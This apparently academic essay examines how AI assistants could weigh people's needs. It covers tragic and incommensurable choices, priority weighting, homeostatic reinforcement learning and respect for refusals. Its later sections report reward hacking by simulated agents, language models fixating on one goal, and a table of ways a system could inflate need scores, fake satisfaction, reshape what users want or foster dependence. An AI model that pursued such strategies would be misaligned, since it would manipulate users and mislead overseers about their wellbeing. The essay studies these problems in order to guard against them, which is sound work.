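Nussbaum would object to both means because she thinks no amount of interesting work could compensate the translator for having nobody to talk to. She considers a choice tragic if every option leaves someone below a threshold. One option may still be better than the rest, but whoever chooses it does a wrong that the benefits don't cancel.

Her example is poor parents in India who keep their children out of school because they need the children's earnings. Cost-benefit analysis can identify the less bad option, but it doesn't prompt anyone to ask why the parents face this choice. Kerala did ask, and introduced flexible school hours and a free lunch worth more than the lost wages. An AI assistant could do something similar on a small scale. If the father needs company every night and his daughter can't go on losing sleep, it could help her apply for respite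 care instead of deciding each night whose need is greater.

A choice can also be hard when nobody falls below a threshold. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses incommensurable options, where neither is better and yet they aren't equal. If the translator can't choose between the plans, a simple test is to improve one slightly, say by adding a monthly lunch with other translators to Plan A. If she still can't choose, the plans are incommensurable, because if they had been equal, the lunch would make her prefer Plan A.

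An AI system that uses any of the rules above can't reach that conclusion, because a formula always ranks one option higher or results in a tie. Some systems instead list every option that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Both of the translator's plans would be on such a list. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could also be on the same list, so it doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones.

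Wang explores combining several models as a remedy. In a crude version, the assistant would apply all the rules in the table and recommend a plan only when they agree. Here they disagree, so it would tell the translator that the answer depends on how much company matters to her. She may not know until she has thought about it, and Wang doubts that current AI systems could do that thinking for her. People can form a preference by deliberating, but a system would have to change its own objectives to do so.

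### Counting who goes short

The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a way of measuring poverty that is consistent with Nussbaum's point about compensation, and the United Nations uses a version of it for its global poverty index. The Alkire-Foster method has two cut-offs. The first is set separately for each need, and anyone below it counts as deprived of that need. The second is the number of deprivations at which a person counts as badly off overall. The final score is the share of people who are badly off multiplied by the average share of needs they lack.

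For example, suppose a company surveys 100 users about the three psychological needs. Sixty have no deprivations, 25 have one, ten have two and five have all three.

| Deprivations needed to count as badly off | Share of users badly off | Average share of needs they lack | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Two | 15% | 78% | 0.117 |
| Three | 5% | 100% | 0.05 |

If someone with two deprivations acquires a third, the final score rises from 0.117 to 0.12, but a simple headcount would not show the change because the share of users who are badly off under the middle rule stays at 15 per cent.

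Nussbaum, like Deci and Ryan, has reason to set the second cut-off at one, since all three think a serious shortfall in any one item on their lists is enough to do harm. A cut-off of two would exclude all 25 people with a single deprivation, including anyone as isolated as the translator under Plan A. Governments often choose a higher cut-off to concentrate limited money on people with several problems. That is sensible for a welfare budget, but less so for a chatbot, which already talks to everybody.

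The method is better for evaluating a system than for training one. A system rewarded for lowering the score would do best by finding people just below a cut-off and raising them just above it, while doing nothing for the people furthest below it.

### Priority for the worst off

Suppose a care agency uses an AI system to allocate 20 hours of volunteer visits a week. Ten of its clients score 4 out of 10 for relatedness, and each hour of company would raise a client's score by one point. An eleventh client has advanced dementia and scores 2. She barely notices visitors, so an hour raises her score by only a hundredth of a point.

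To maximise the total, the system would send every volunteer to the other ten, who could all reach 6. Many philosophers think that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, a position Derek Parfit called the priority view. Economists often express it by weighting a small gain to someone at score *x* by *x*^(−*ε*), where *ε* sets how strong the priority is.

| *ε* | How much a small gain counts at score 2, compared with score 4 |
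|---|---|
| 0 | The same |
| 1 | Twice as much |
| 2 | 4 times as much |
| 7 | 128 times as much |
| No limit | Absolute priority for the person at 2 |

An hour of visiting does 100 times as much for each of the other clients as for the woman with dementia. She would get some of the time only if *ε* were above about 4.2, the value at which a small gain at score 2 counts 100 times as much as one at score 6. She would come first only if *ε* were above about 6.6, the value at which a small gain at score 2 counts 100 times as much as one at score 4. Under absolute priority she would get all 20 hours, because she would still be the worst off at the end of the week, with a score of 2.2. Ten lonely people who could have reached 6 would stay at 4. Heitzig and Potham's formula for people's total power has a similar parameter, and setting it high has a similar drawback.

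Most people would probably still want the woman to get some visits, perhaps because her score might be wrong or because nobody should be left entirely alone. The agency could guarantee everyone an hour and allocate the other nine with a moderate *ε*. It would have to defend that choice to the families, as it would any other.

Wang describes a good division of labour between researchers and policymakers in work on donated livers. Offering organs over a wider area helps sicker patients, but the longer journeys can damage the organs. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of possible policies and worked out how many deaths each would lead to and how unequal access would be between regions. They could discard any policy that was worse than another in every respect, and they left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

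In the translator's house, whose need comes first changes over time. If her father is frightened on a single night, his need is probably greater than hers, and the assistant should wake her. By the tenth night in a row, she may be worse off than he is. The assistant has to keep track of what each of them has already lost through its decisions. Ideally, she and her father would agree on a rule over breakfast, when neither is desperate.

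### Building a rule into an AI system

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a single reward. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, it receives a separate reward for each goal, and a utility function combines them. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) argues that this suits AI alignment, because developers can treat safety, fairness and legal limits as separate goals.

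The rule for combining scores affects which methods a developer can use. *Risk Aware and Multi-Objective Decision Making with Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) explains that if the utility function is a weighted sum with known weights, a developer can convert the problem to one with a single reward and use ordinary methods. The arithmetic mean is a weighted sum, but the geometric mean, the worst score and thresholds aren't, so they generally require multi-objective methods.

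Developers also have to decide whether to combine each user's scores before or after averaging across users. Suppose a system gives half its users 10 for competence and 0 for relatedness, and the other half the reverse. Averaging first gives 5 for each need and a geometric mean of 5, even though every user's own geometric mean is 0. For needs, the developer should combine each person's scores first and then average the results, because one person's friends don't make another person less lonely.

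Another design treats each need as having a set point, like the temperature on a thermostat. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes, the reward is the reduction in distance from the set points. A common version squares each shortfall and adds up the squares:

*D* = (shortfall 1)² + (shortfall 2)² + (shortfall 3)²

The system earns a reward whenever *D* falls. Squaring the shortfalls gives priority to the most neglected need. If the set point is 10, Plan A has shortfalls of 1, 1 and 8, so its *D* is 66. Plan B has three shortfalls of 4, so its *D* is 48. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes some designs that also give each need its own sub-agent, which learns separately and competes with the others over what to do next.

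A set point also lets a system stop pursuing a goal once it is reached, which is its main attraction for AI safety. Too much food or sleep is harmful, so a system that kept both in range would have no reason to increase either without limit. But the psychological needs may not work this way. Deci and Ryan argue that people naturally keep seeking growth, in contrast to older theories in which a satisfied organism comes to rest. *Psychological needs as basic motives, not just experiential requirements* (2009) reports that people who lacked autonomy, competence or relatedness wanted more of it, but that those with a surplus did not want less. A system that treated 7 as the right amount of competence and penalised any excess would have a reason to stop the translator getting better at her job. The developer should therefore penalise only shortfalls in these needs.

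### What happened when researchers tried it

Writing down a sensible rule doesn't guarantee that a system will follow it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents three needs, for exploring, picking things up and opening doors, with a reward based on the sum of squares. The agents also had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the needs grew quickly, some agents learned to keep dropping the key and picking it up again, which relieved one need while the other two rose to their maximum. This strategy was bad even by the agents' own reward. Their average return was −0.94, although all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked had solutions worth at least 0.96.

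In another version, the agents could press a button that reset all their needs. Agents that ignored the task could earn at most 0.75 per episode, less than the best solution in every layout tested. But agents with the button solved the main puzzle in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it, so limiting the reward was not enough by itself to keep them working. In a further test, a penalty of 0.1 per press brought the agents back to the task in every run.

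Language models have also shown a tendency to pursue one goal and neglect another. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) asked two models to keep a pair of quantities near their targets for 100 steps. The models earned a point for each unit they added, but lost 110 points at every step they were 11 units over a target. They saw the rewards for each quantity separately and seemed to understand the task. They often did well for tens of steps, then began to increase one quantity without limit and ignore the other. They could wait and do nothing when managing one quantity, but had trouble doing so with two.

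Those models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are small and now about two years old, so newer models may do much better. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also identified many of the failures by reading logs. The result is still useful in practice because a short test would have missed the problem, and a household assistant has to balance two people's needs for years.

### When someone refuses

The father has told the assistant to stop reminding him about his tablets. Self-determination theory and Doyal and Gough's theory both count autonomy as a need, but this protects his refusal less than one might expect. Suppose he scores 8 for autonomy and 4 for health if the assistant respects his refusal, but 5 for autonomy and 8 for health if it arranges for someone to crush the tablets into his soup. The second option has a higher arithmetic mean, a higher geometric mean, a higher worst score and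 more needs at 5 or above.

A developer could give autonomy more weight, but a large enough gain in health would still outweigh it. Keeping refusals out of the calculation is more reliable. The assistant would use its scores to decide what to suggest, but it would not override a competent person's refusal, whatever the scores.

Medicine already works roughly like this. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, an adult can make a decision if he can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it up and communicate his choice. Making an unwise choice doesn't prove that he lacks these abilities. In an English case from the 1990s, a man with schizophrenia, who believed he had been a great doctor, refused to have a gangrenous leg amputated. A surgeon put his chance of surviving without the operation at no more than 15 per cent. The court upheld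 his refusal because he understood what he was refusing.

The strongest objection is that people may later regret their choices. If the father has a stroke, he may wish somebody had pushed him harder, and his daughter will bear much of the burden. This is a good reason for the assistant to make sure he understands the risk, and to suggest asking his doctor about a drug that doesn't make him dizzy, since he may object to the dizziness and not to the treatment itself. The possibility of regret doesn't justify deceiving him, because once he found out, he would have no reason to trust the assistant about anything else.

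Respecting a refusal also doesn't oblige the assistant to do whatever he asks. If he told it to assure his daughter that he was taking the tablets, it could decline to lie to her and still leave the decision about the tablets to him. If he wanted to drive while dizzy, he could hurt other people, so his refusal to stop would carry much less weight.

A system may sometimes act against what a competent person says in the moment if that person authorised it beforehand. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which users ask a system to help them keep to their own higher goals, from a system imposing those goals on them. The father could tell the assistant in the morning to ignore him if he gets irritable about the tablets at bedtime. He should be able to cancel the arrangement when he is calm, or the assistant could overrule him permanently. London and Heidari would also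 allow slight interference in a rare emergency, when there is no time to explain.

A refusal carries less authority when the person isn't competent to decide, or may not be. If the father were suddenly confused and couldn't say what the tablets were for, the assistant should call his daughter or a doctor. If his life were in immediate danger, it should call an ambulance, since the crew can assess him in person and a mistaken call does little harm.

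The assistant shouldn't make the final judgement about competence. Suppose that 1 refusal in 200 comes from someone who isn't competent, and that the assistant judges competence correctly 95 per cent of the time. Out of 10,000 refusals, it would correctly identify about 48 incompetent people and wrongly judge about 500 others incompetent. If it alerted a relative or a nurse each time, those 500 people would have an annoying conversation. If it acted on its own judgement, it would override about ten competent people for every one who needed help.

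An assistant that never overrode a refusal could still pressure someone into giving in. It might bring up strokes every evening for a month, until the father took the tablets just to make it stop. Its logs would then show that his health had improved and that he had stopped objecting.

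## Can an AI system fake or manipulate the satisfaction of needs?

If the father took his tablets only to stop the reminders, the assistant's logs would still look as though his needs were better met. This could happen without the assistant intending it. When a developer rewards a system for signs that people's needs are met, training reinforces whatever produces those signs, even if it doesn't meet the needs.

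*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* describes one version of this problem, "social reward hacking", in which an AI system uses social cues to shape what users want and how they see things. This earns the system short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harms users' long-term well-being. The problem may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because there is then no attacker to guard against.

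### Four ways to get a good score

A system could score well on people's needs in at least four ways that the developer didn't want:

| What the system does | Autonomy | Competence | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflates the score without changing the experience | It wears the user down until he stops objecting, and the log records agreement | It sends the survey only to users who have just finished something successfully | It sends the survey only on days when the user has seen friends |
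| Creates a hollow experience, with nothing behind it | The user chooses freely among three options that all suit the provider | The user feels skilled at programming, but the system wrote most of the code | The user feels missed by a companion that sends everyone the same message |
| Changes what people expect or want | The user comes to find decisions tiring and is glad to hand them over | The user stops caring whether she can write without help | The user decides that one visitor a month is plenty |
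| Makes people depend on it | The user decides well, but only after talking to the system | The user does good work that she can't do alone | The companion is the user's only regular company |

An inflated score leaves people no better off, and careful questioning would usually reveal the problem. Experiences that feel satisfying without meeting the need, which resemble Max-Neef's pseudo-satisfiers, are harder to detect because people sincerely report being satisfied. If someone has come to want less, even a perfect measure of satisfaction would not reveal a problem. A person who depends on the system may have the need met, but only while the system stays available on terms they can accept.

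Changed wants and dependence aren't always harmful. People grow out of wanting to win every argument, and most people who wear glasses don't mind depending on them. It matters how the change came about, and what would happen if the AI system went away.

### Feeling in control and being in control

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that AI systems that try to do what people intend could leave them feeling autonomous, competent and connected while they lose real control over their lives. Such a system can succeed by carrying out an intention or by changing it, and changing it will sometimes be easier. People may not notice, because feeling in control is poor evidence of being in control.

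According to one leading account, the brain predicts what an action will do and compares the prediction with what happens. If they match, the person feels responsible for the result. This comparison works well for telling whether someone moved their own arm or somebody else moved it, but it doesn't show where the person got the idea of moving it.

Mitelut and colleagues support this with psychological findings about false or misleading feelings of control:

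- Priming can make people feel they caused an event that they didn't cause.
- People can feel responsible for an outside event that happens to match what they predicted.
- Regular patterns can give people a sense of control whatever their actions really do.
- People can feel some control over someone else's actions when those actions fit their own intentions.
- People tend to prefer actions they can control, or that have an immediate effect, over actions with better results.

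Mitelut and colleagues don't think innate needs would protect people where this feeling doesn't. Even if everyone has a drive for autonomy, they don't expect it to make people resist a system that took their autonomy away. A slave might feel close to other slaves, feel good at forced work, and feel some autonomy in choosing among the few options left. Likewise, an advanced AI system could keep all three psychological needs satisfied while people lost political and economic power. In the extreme case, which they call "domestication", people would give up much of their control over the world in return for little more than having their basic biological drives met.

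The argument shows that satisfied needs don't guarantee real control, but the experiments give only limited support to the frightening version of it. Many of them concern simple events and judgements that take about a second. Someone who wrongly thinks they moved a cursor could still know that they can't afford to leave their job. Self-determination theory also defines autonomy as acting willingly, which is different from feeling that one caused something. Forced labour is one of the theory's clearest cases of frustrated autonomy, so the theory predicts that most slaves would feel the pressure.

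People do notice some restrictions. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs et al., 2024) had 274 participants supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible actions, but for some participants an AI system greyed out all but one, two or four. Those left with a single action decided more accurately, because that action was always right. They also felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful than people with two or more choices, and the difference grew as the task went on. A system that took away every alternative would therefore probably lower its own score for users' autonomy, but a system that left two options might not, even if it had removed the other four.

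Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, value judgements that weren't really theirs, or actions that didn't match their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were higher when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and seemed to send what they got. A few later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Yet they had chosen to send those messages, and if surveyed that day, they might have reported plenty of autonomy.

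### The reply from self-determination theory

A self-determination theorist could answer that a questionnaire score is only an indicator of whether a need is met. Vansteenkiste and colleagues expect a need's effects to appear in behaviour and biology as well as in feelings. A false sense of competence should therefore eventually lead the person to fail at something or start avoiding it. If neither ever happened, the theorist could reasonably question whether the sense of competence was false.

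This reply is harder to make for autonomy, because a person who gladly acts on a wish that a system gave them is still acting willingly. The theorist would have to show that such wishes serve people less well over time, and nobody has tested that properly.

Recognizing that reports are only an indicator of satisfied needs also does little to stop a system trained on those reports from learning to manipulate them. Doctors know that a thermometer reading is only an indicator of fever, but if a hospital paid nurses for low readings, some would still learn to take patients' temperatures just after a cold drink.

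Suppose a company compares two versions of an AI companion using a monthly survey of relatedness. One version helps users get back in touch with old friends, which raises their average score by a lasting 0.1 points. The other becomes especially affectionate the evening before the survey, which raises the score by 0.2 points for a day. The affectionate version would win the comparison even if everyone at the company agreed that the survey was only an indicator of relatedness.

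But the theory helps the company decide what else to measure. If it repeated the survey two weeks later, on a date the system couldn't predict, the friendship version would be ahead by 0.1 points. The company could also check vitality and sleep, which should improve if relatedness has really improved.

### Companions and loneliness

Chatbots can relieve loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week scored about 7.6 points lower on loneliness after a session than before it, from an average of 36.6. This drop shrank over the week. Loneliness also fell gradually in the comparison group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. A company that surveyed its users every day without a comparison group could easily credit its chatbot with that gradual decline.

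Longer trials are less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. By the end, participants were very slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

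That study is best known for finding that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it, and less social with other people, even after accounting for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. The conversation topics were assigned, so they give better evidence about causation, and their effects were small and mixed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent on the chatbot.

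Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned participants to either chat with the companion Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, and the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A trial of this size could miss small effects, but the result gives some reason to doubt that companions are inherently addictive.

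*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which varied how much the AI acted like a friend. The researchers altered the internal activity of a language model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and sometimes claimed to have had personal experiences. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the versions made to seek a relationship with those made to avoid one.

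| Measure | Difference for relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found it, first session | 11 points higher out of 100 |
| How engaging people found it, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference |
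| Social health after four weeks | 0.04 standard deviations higher, not significant |

People felt better understood by the warm versions, but afterwards they were no less lonely and no better connected. This is probably the best evidence so far that an experience of relatedness can be hollow. The feeling of being understood faded over the month, and faster with the warm versions. This gives the self-determination theorist some support, because people's sense of connection seems to have adjusted partly to the connection they actually had.

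Their attachment didn't fade with it. Kirk and colleagues classified 23 per cent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional topics. At the end, 44 per cent of participants spent extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Some were surely being polite, but participants were twice as likely to do this after a month as a separate group was after a single conversation.

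Some of this may be harmless. The sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and 45 per cent liked the AI more as they grew more attached to it. The trial compared warm AI with cold AI, so it can't show whether either was better than no AI. But it does show that a few weeks of conversation can change what people want and believe. Users of the warm versions saw the AI as more like a friend and became somewhat more inclined to believe AI systems are conscious. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth, and Kirk and colleagues calculated that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level.

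AI companionship could also do harm by replacing human contact. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced interaction with humans. A developer that asked users only how they felt about their companion would miss this effect.

### Skill, confidence and dependence

Software can produce a feeling of competence fairly easily. In *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had 295 participants test a chat interface. An AI agent then told most of them that it was developing a messaging app and asked for their help. The request was part of the experiment. Participants who helped became less lonely, and the effect was larger when the agent told them how crucial their advice was or made clear that helping was optional. The agent also tried to bond with some participants by chatting about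 music and films, and might claim to be a huge fan of the same singer, but mood improved more among participants who didn't have this conversation.

All of this happened in one session, so nobody knows how long the benefits lasted. The participants at least gave real opinions about messaging apps. Still, a system rewarded for users' sense of competence could learn to invent jobs for them.

Denton and colleagues warn that people can get a false sense of competence when they use AI in place of a skill they will eventually need. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had participants solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar, then took the AI away without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

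| After the AI was gone | People who had used AI | People who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, problems solved | 57% | 74% |
| First experiment, problems skipped | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment, problems solved | 71% | 77% |
| Second experiment, problems skipped | 10% | 7% (difference not significant) |

The second experiment is more reliable because the researchers used a test beforehand to decide whom to exclude. In the first, they excluded people who did badly in the practice stage, which weak participants with AI could pass by copying answers. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points in the first experiment to 6 in the second. That is still a noticeable loss after a session of about fifteen minutes, during which the AI users had been getting more answers right than everyone else.

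Most AI users in the second experiment said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated, but the result is consistent with the case for a tutor that gives hints. The experiments don't show that AI destroys existing skills, because the AI users had practised less and some may have been annoyed at losing the AI's help.

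Young adults who use chatbots heavily describe something similar. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 said they felt dependent on AI chatbots. They described using chatbots constantly, wanting to save effort, and handing over tasks. Participants linked dependence to losing abilities and feeling inadequate. Yet those who felt dependent didn't score as dependent on existing scales, many of which borrow from addiction research, so a company that used one of those scales as a safety check could have missed them.

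The dependent group agreed more strongly than the others that they used chatbots to improve their abilities. Perhaps they were right, and were improving some abilities while losing others. Milton and colleagues used self-determination theory to interpret the answers but didn't measure the three needs, so we can't tell from the survey whether these people were less competent or only worried that they were.

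### When people have learned to want less

Sen and Nussbaum worried about misleading satisfaction long before there were chatbots. People who have gone without something for years often stop wanting it, because constant disappointment is hard to live with. If a government judges their lives by how satisfied they are, it will conclude that they need little help. Sen's best-known evidence is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, although widows were a particularly deprived group. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in rural India who had no reliable clean water and didn't complain until they learned from a government programme that they were entitled to better.

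Both conclude that satisfaction can't be the measure of how well someone is doing. Opportunities are a better measure because they don't improve when people's expectations fall. A man may tell his companion that one visitor a month is plenty, and mean it, but his contentment doesn't affect whether anyone would come if he asked.

Measuring opportunities also gives some protection against inflated scores and hollow experiences. An AI companion that makes a user feel popular can't easily get his sister to answer his calls.

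In Sen's and Nussbaum's cases, people had poor options first and then learned to want less, but with AI the order may be reversed. An AI companion could reduce a man's wish for company while his friends were still inviting him out. For the first few months, anyone checking his opportunities would find nothing wrong. By the time his friends stopped inviting him, he might no longer mind.

The argument is also easy to abuse, because it can be used to dismiss any disagreement with a list of needs as a preference distorted by deprivation. To conclude this about the man who says he prefers to be alone, a chatbot would need evidence beyond the preference itself, such as how it began or whether he still holds it after a friend invites him to dinner.

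### Options that exist only on paper

A system rewarded for creating opportunities could learn to fake those too. It could put the lonely user on the mailing lists of twelve clubs and write to old colleagues in the user's name, collecting a dozen replies such as "we must meet up some time". Each would count as an opportunity until the user tried to act on it and failed. A list of clubs also wouldn't show whether the user still had the confidence to walk into a room of strangers.

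Dependence is a bigger weakness. Suppose a companion app introduces housebound users to one another, arranges lifts and translates for those who don't share a language. These are real opportunities, and London and Heidari's model would count them because it includes any AI system a person could realistically get. But they would disappear if the company closed or doubled its prices.

Companies have already changed AI companions in ways that hurt their users. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* cites reports of heartbreak after rule changes on sexual content, distress during routine maintenance, and grief when services shut down. Replika's chatbots have also discouraged users from deleting the app.

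A developer could partly correct for this by asking what each user could still do if the system stopped tomorrow. Heitzig and Potham similarly propose that a system should always assume a small chance of its own failure. But if that chance is too small, other friends will add almost nothing to the user's score.

### Checking reports against the world

The first defence is to combine people's own reports with outside facts, as Martela proposes. If a user reports feeling very close to people but hasn't seen anyone for a month, a developer has a reason to look further. Averaging the two measures would hide this disagreement, because someone who scores 9 out of 10 for felt connection and 1 for actual contact has the same average as someone who scores 5 for both.

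Collecting outside facts can have other drawbacks. To know who visits a user, a system would have to watch the door or read the user's messages, and people may stop visiting if they know about the monitoring. A company could avoid most of these problems by studying a few thousand paid volunteers instead of every user.

The best test for dependence is to take the system away for a while, as Liu and colleagues did, and compare its users with people who never had it. A tutoring company could do this every term with an ordinary exam. The results need interpretation, since people do worse without many things they are right to rely on. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who has GPS isn't disempowered by being unable to navigate by the stars. They would worry about the loss of skills that people need to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them and act on it.

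Withdrawal is harder to interpret for relatedness. People also miss good friends, so sadness alone wouldn't show that an AI companion had done harm. A more informative test would be whether users called anyone during a two-week break and whether anyone answered. Suddenly taking a companion away could be dangerous for someone in crisis, so the company would need to use volunteers, warn them beforehand and provide human support.

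Developers could also keep some measures out of training, since a system can't directly learn to raise a score that never affects its rewards. This protection weakens if the company keeps using the same score to choose between versions. Suppose it tests 20 versions of a companion on 400 users each, and all are equally good for relatedness. Chance would typically shift each version's average by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the version with the highest score would seem about 0.09 standard deviations better than it was. Repeated selection also favours any version that happens to influence how people answer. The company should therefore save one measure, and a fresh group of users, for the final decision. Ideally, an outside body would keep the measure.

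### Limits on changing what people want

None of these checks deals well with changes in what people want. To address this, *Constructive Alignment* proposes five limits on how an AI system may influence people's preferences. The system would try to improve people's well-being, but only within these limits.

| Limit | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system doesn't create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values | How to measure the conflict, and how much to allow |
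| Reflective endorsement | Looking back, the person approves of how things went | When to ask, and what counts as approval |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences stay close to what they would otherwise have been | What "otherwise" means, and how close is close enough |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape the person's preferences don't get worse | Who decides what counts as an error |
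| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is about what the person wants, the more it protects their future options | How to count the options |

Bounded influence is the limit that applies most directly to companions. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance at time *t* between a person's expected preferences with the system and their expected preferences under some baseline, such as having no companion. The system must satisfy two conditions:

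Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every time *t*

Suppose a man would otherwise want to spend three evenings a week with other people, but his AI companion lowers that number by a tenth of an evening each week. After ten weeks he wants only two evenings, and the weekly gaps add up to 5.5. If *B* is 5, the system breaks the first condition in the tenth week. If *δ* is 0.5, it breaks the second condition in the sixth week, when the gap reaches 0.6.

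*Constructive Alignment* presents *δ* as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula caps the size of the gap. A companion that cut the man's wish for company by half an evening in a single week would therefore pass. The formula also compares averages over possible futures, so a system equally likely to make him much more or much less sociable might register no influence. A developer could fix both problems fairly easily. The baseline is harder to establish because nobody can observe what this man would have wanted without the companion, though a randomised trial could estimate it for the average user.

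The cumulative limit seems worth having despite these problems. In a simple simulation, Mitelut and colleagues found that AI systems could drastically change people's values even when they had ten to a hundred times less effect than other influences. They too suggest fixed limits on how far a system may affect what people value, and they want developers to protect people's long-term control as a separate goal.

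Reflective endorsement would be weak on its own, because a system could satisfy it by persuading the man that he never liked company much. Bounded influence makes that harder, but it also protects preferences that deprivation has already shaped. A system that helped Nussbaum's malnourished women to expect clean water could exceed its influence budget. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, but it doesn't settle which baseline to use instead.

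Epistemic integrity is probably the easiest limit to apply now, because a developer doesn't need a theory of the user's preferences to stop an AI companion from claiming that it went to school in Leeds. Claims about feelings are harder to set rules for, since people disagree about whether AI systems could have feelings. But a developer can at least forbid a companion from saying it has been thinking about someone all day when it hasn't been running.

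### Which target is easiest to manipulate?

The table gives a rough judgement of how exposed each target is if a developer uses it in training without the defences above.

| Target | Inflated scores | Hollow experiences | Changed wants | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate preferences, from ratings | High | High | High | High |
| Informed preferences | Moderate | Low, if the person would object on learning the truth | High | Moderate |
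| The three psychological needs, from questionnaires | High | High at first, perhaps less later | Moderate | High |
| Doyal and Gough's health and autonomy, from outside measures | Low for health, moderate for autonomy | Low for health, moderate for autonomy | Low for health, moderate for autonomy | Moderate |
| Capabilities | Moderate, because of paper options | Low | Low, but slow to show a problem | High, unless options from the provider don't count |
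| Heitzig and Potham's general power | Moderate, because it depends on the system's own model | Low | Low | Moderate, if the system allows for its own failure |

Immediate preferences are the goal most open to manipulation, because a system can fully satisfy them by changing what people want into something it can supply. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Some of those users may have wanted to defer to the AI, which they're entitled to do. A model trained to predict which answers people would find helpful, honest and harmless also sometimes favoured potentially disempowering answers. Kirk and colleagues found that early ratings overestimated how engaging people would find a warm AI after a month.

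Needs have one advantage over preferences here. Chen and colleagues found that satisfying a need was linked to well-being regardless of how much people wanted it satisfied, so someone who had lost interest in company might still suffer without it, and the harm could appear in other measures. But a developer who measures needs only by asking people loses much of this advantage, because a survey about relatedness is then just a slower and more thoughtful kind of rating.

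The risk also differs from one need to another. The lonely user's sleep would be hard to fake for long, because people who sleep too little make mistakes and fall ill even if they have come to expect it. Company is much easier to fake, and companion apps charge users for the imitation. In Chi and colleagues' experiment, people given goals by an AI noticed straight away that the goals didn't feel like their own, but they had past goals of their own for comparison. Someone who grows up with an AI companion may have much less to compare it with.
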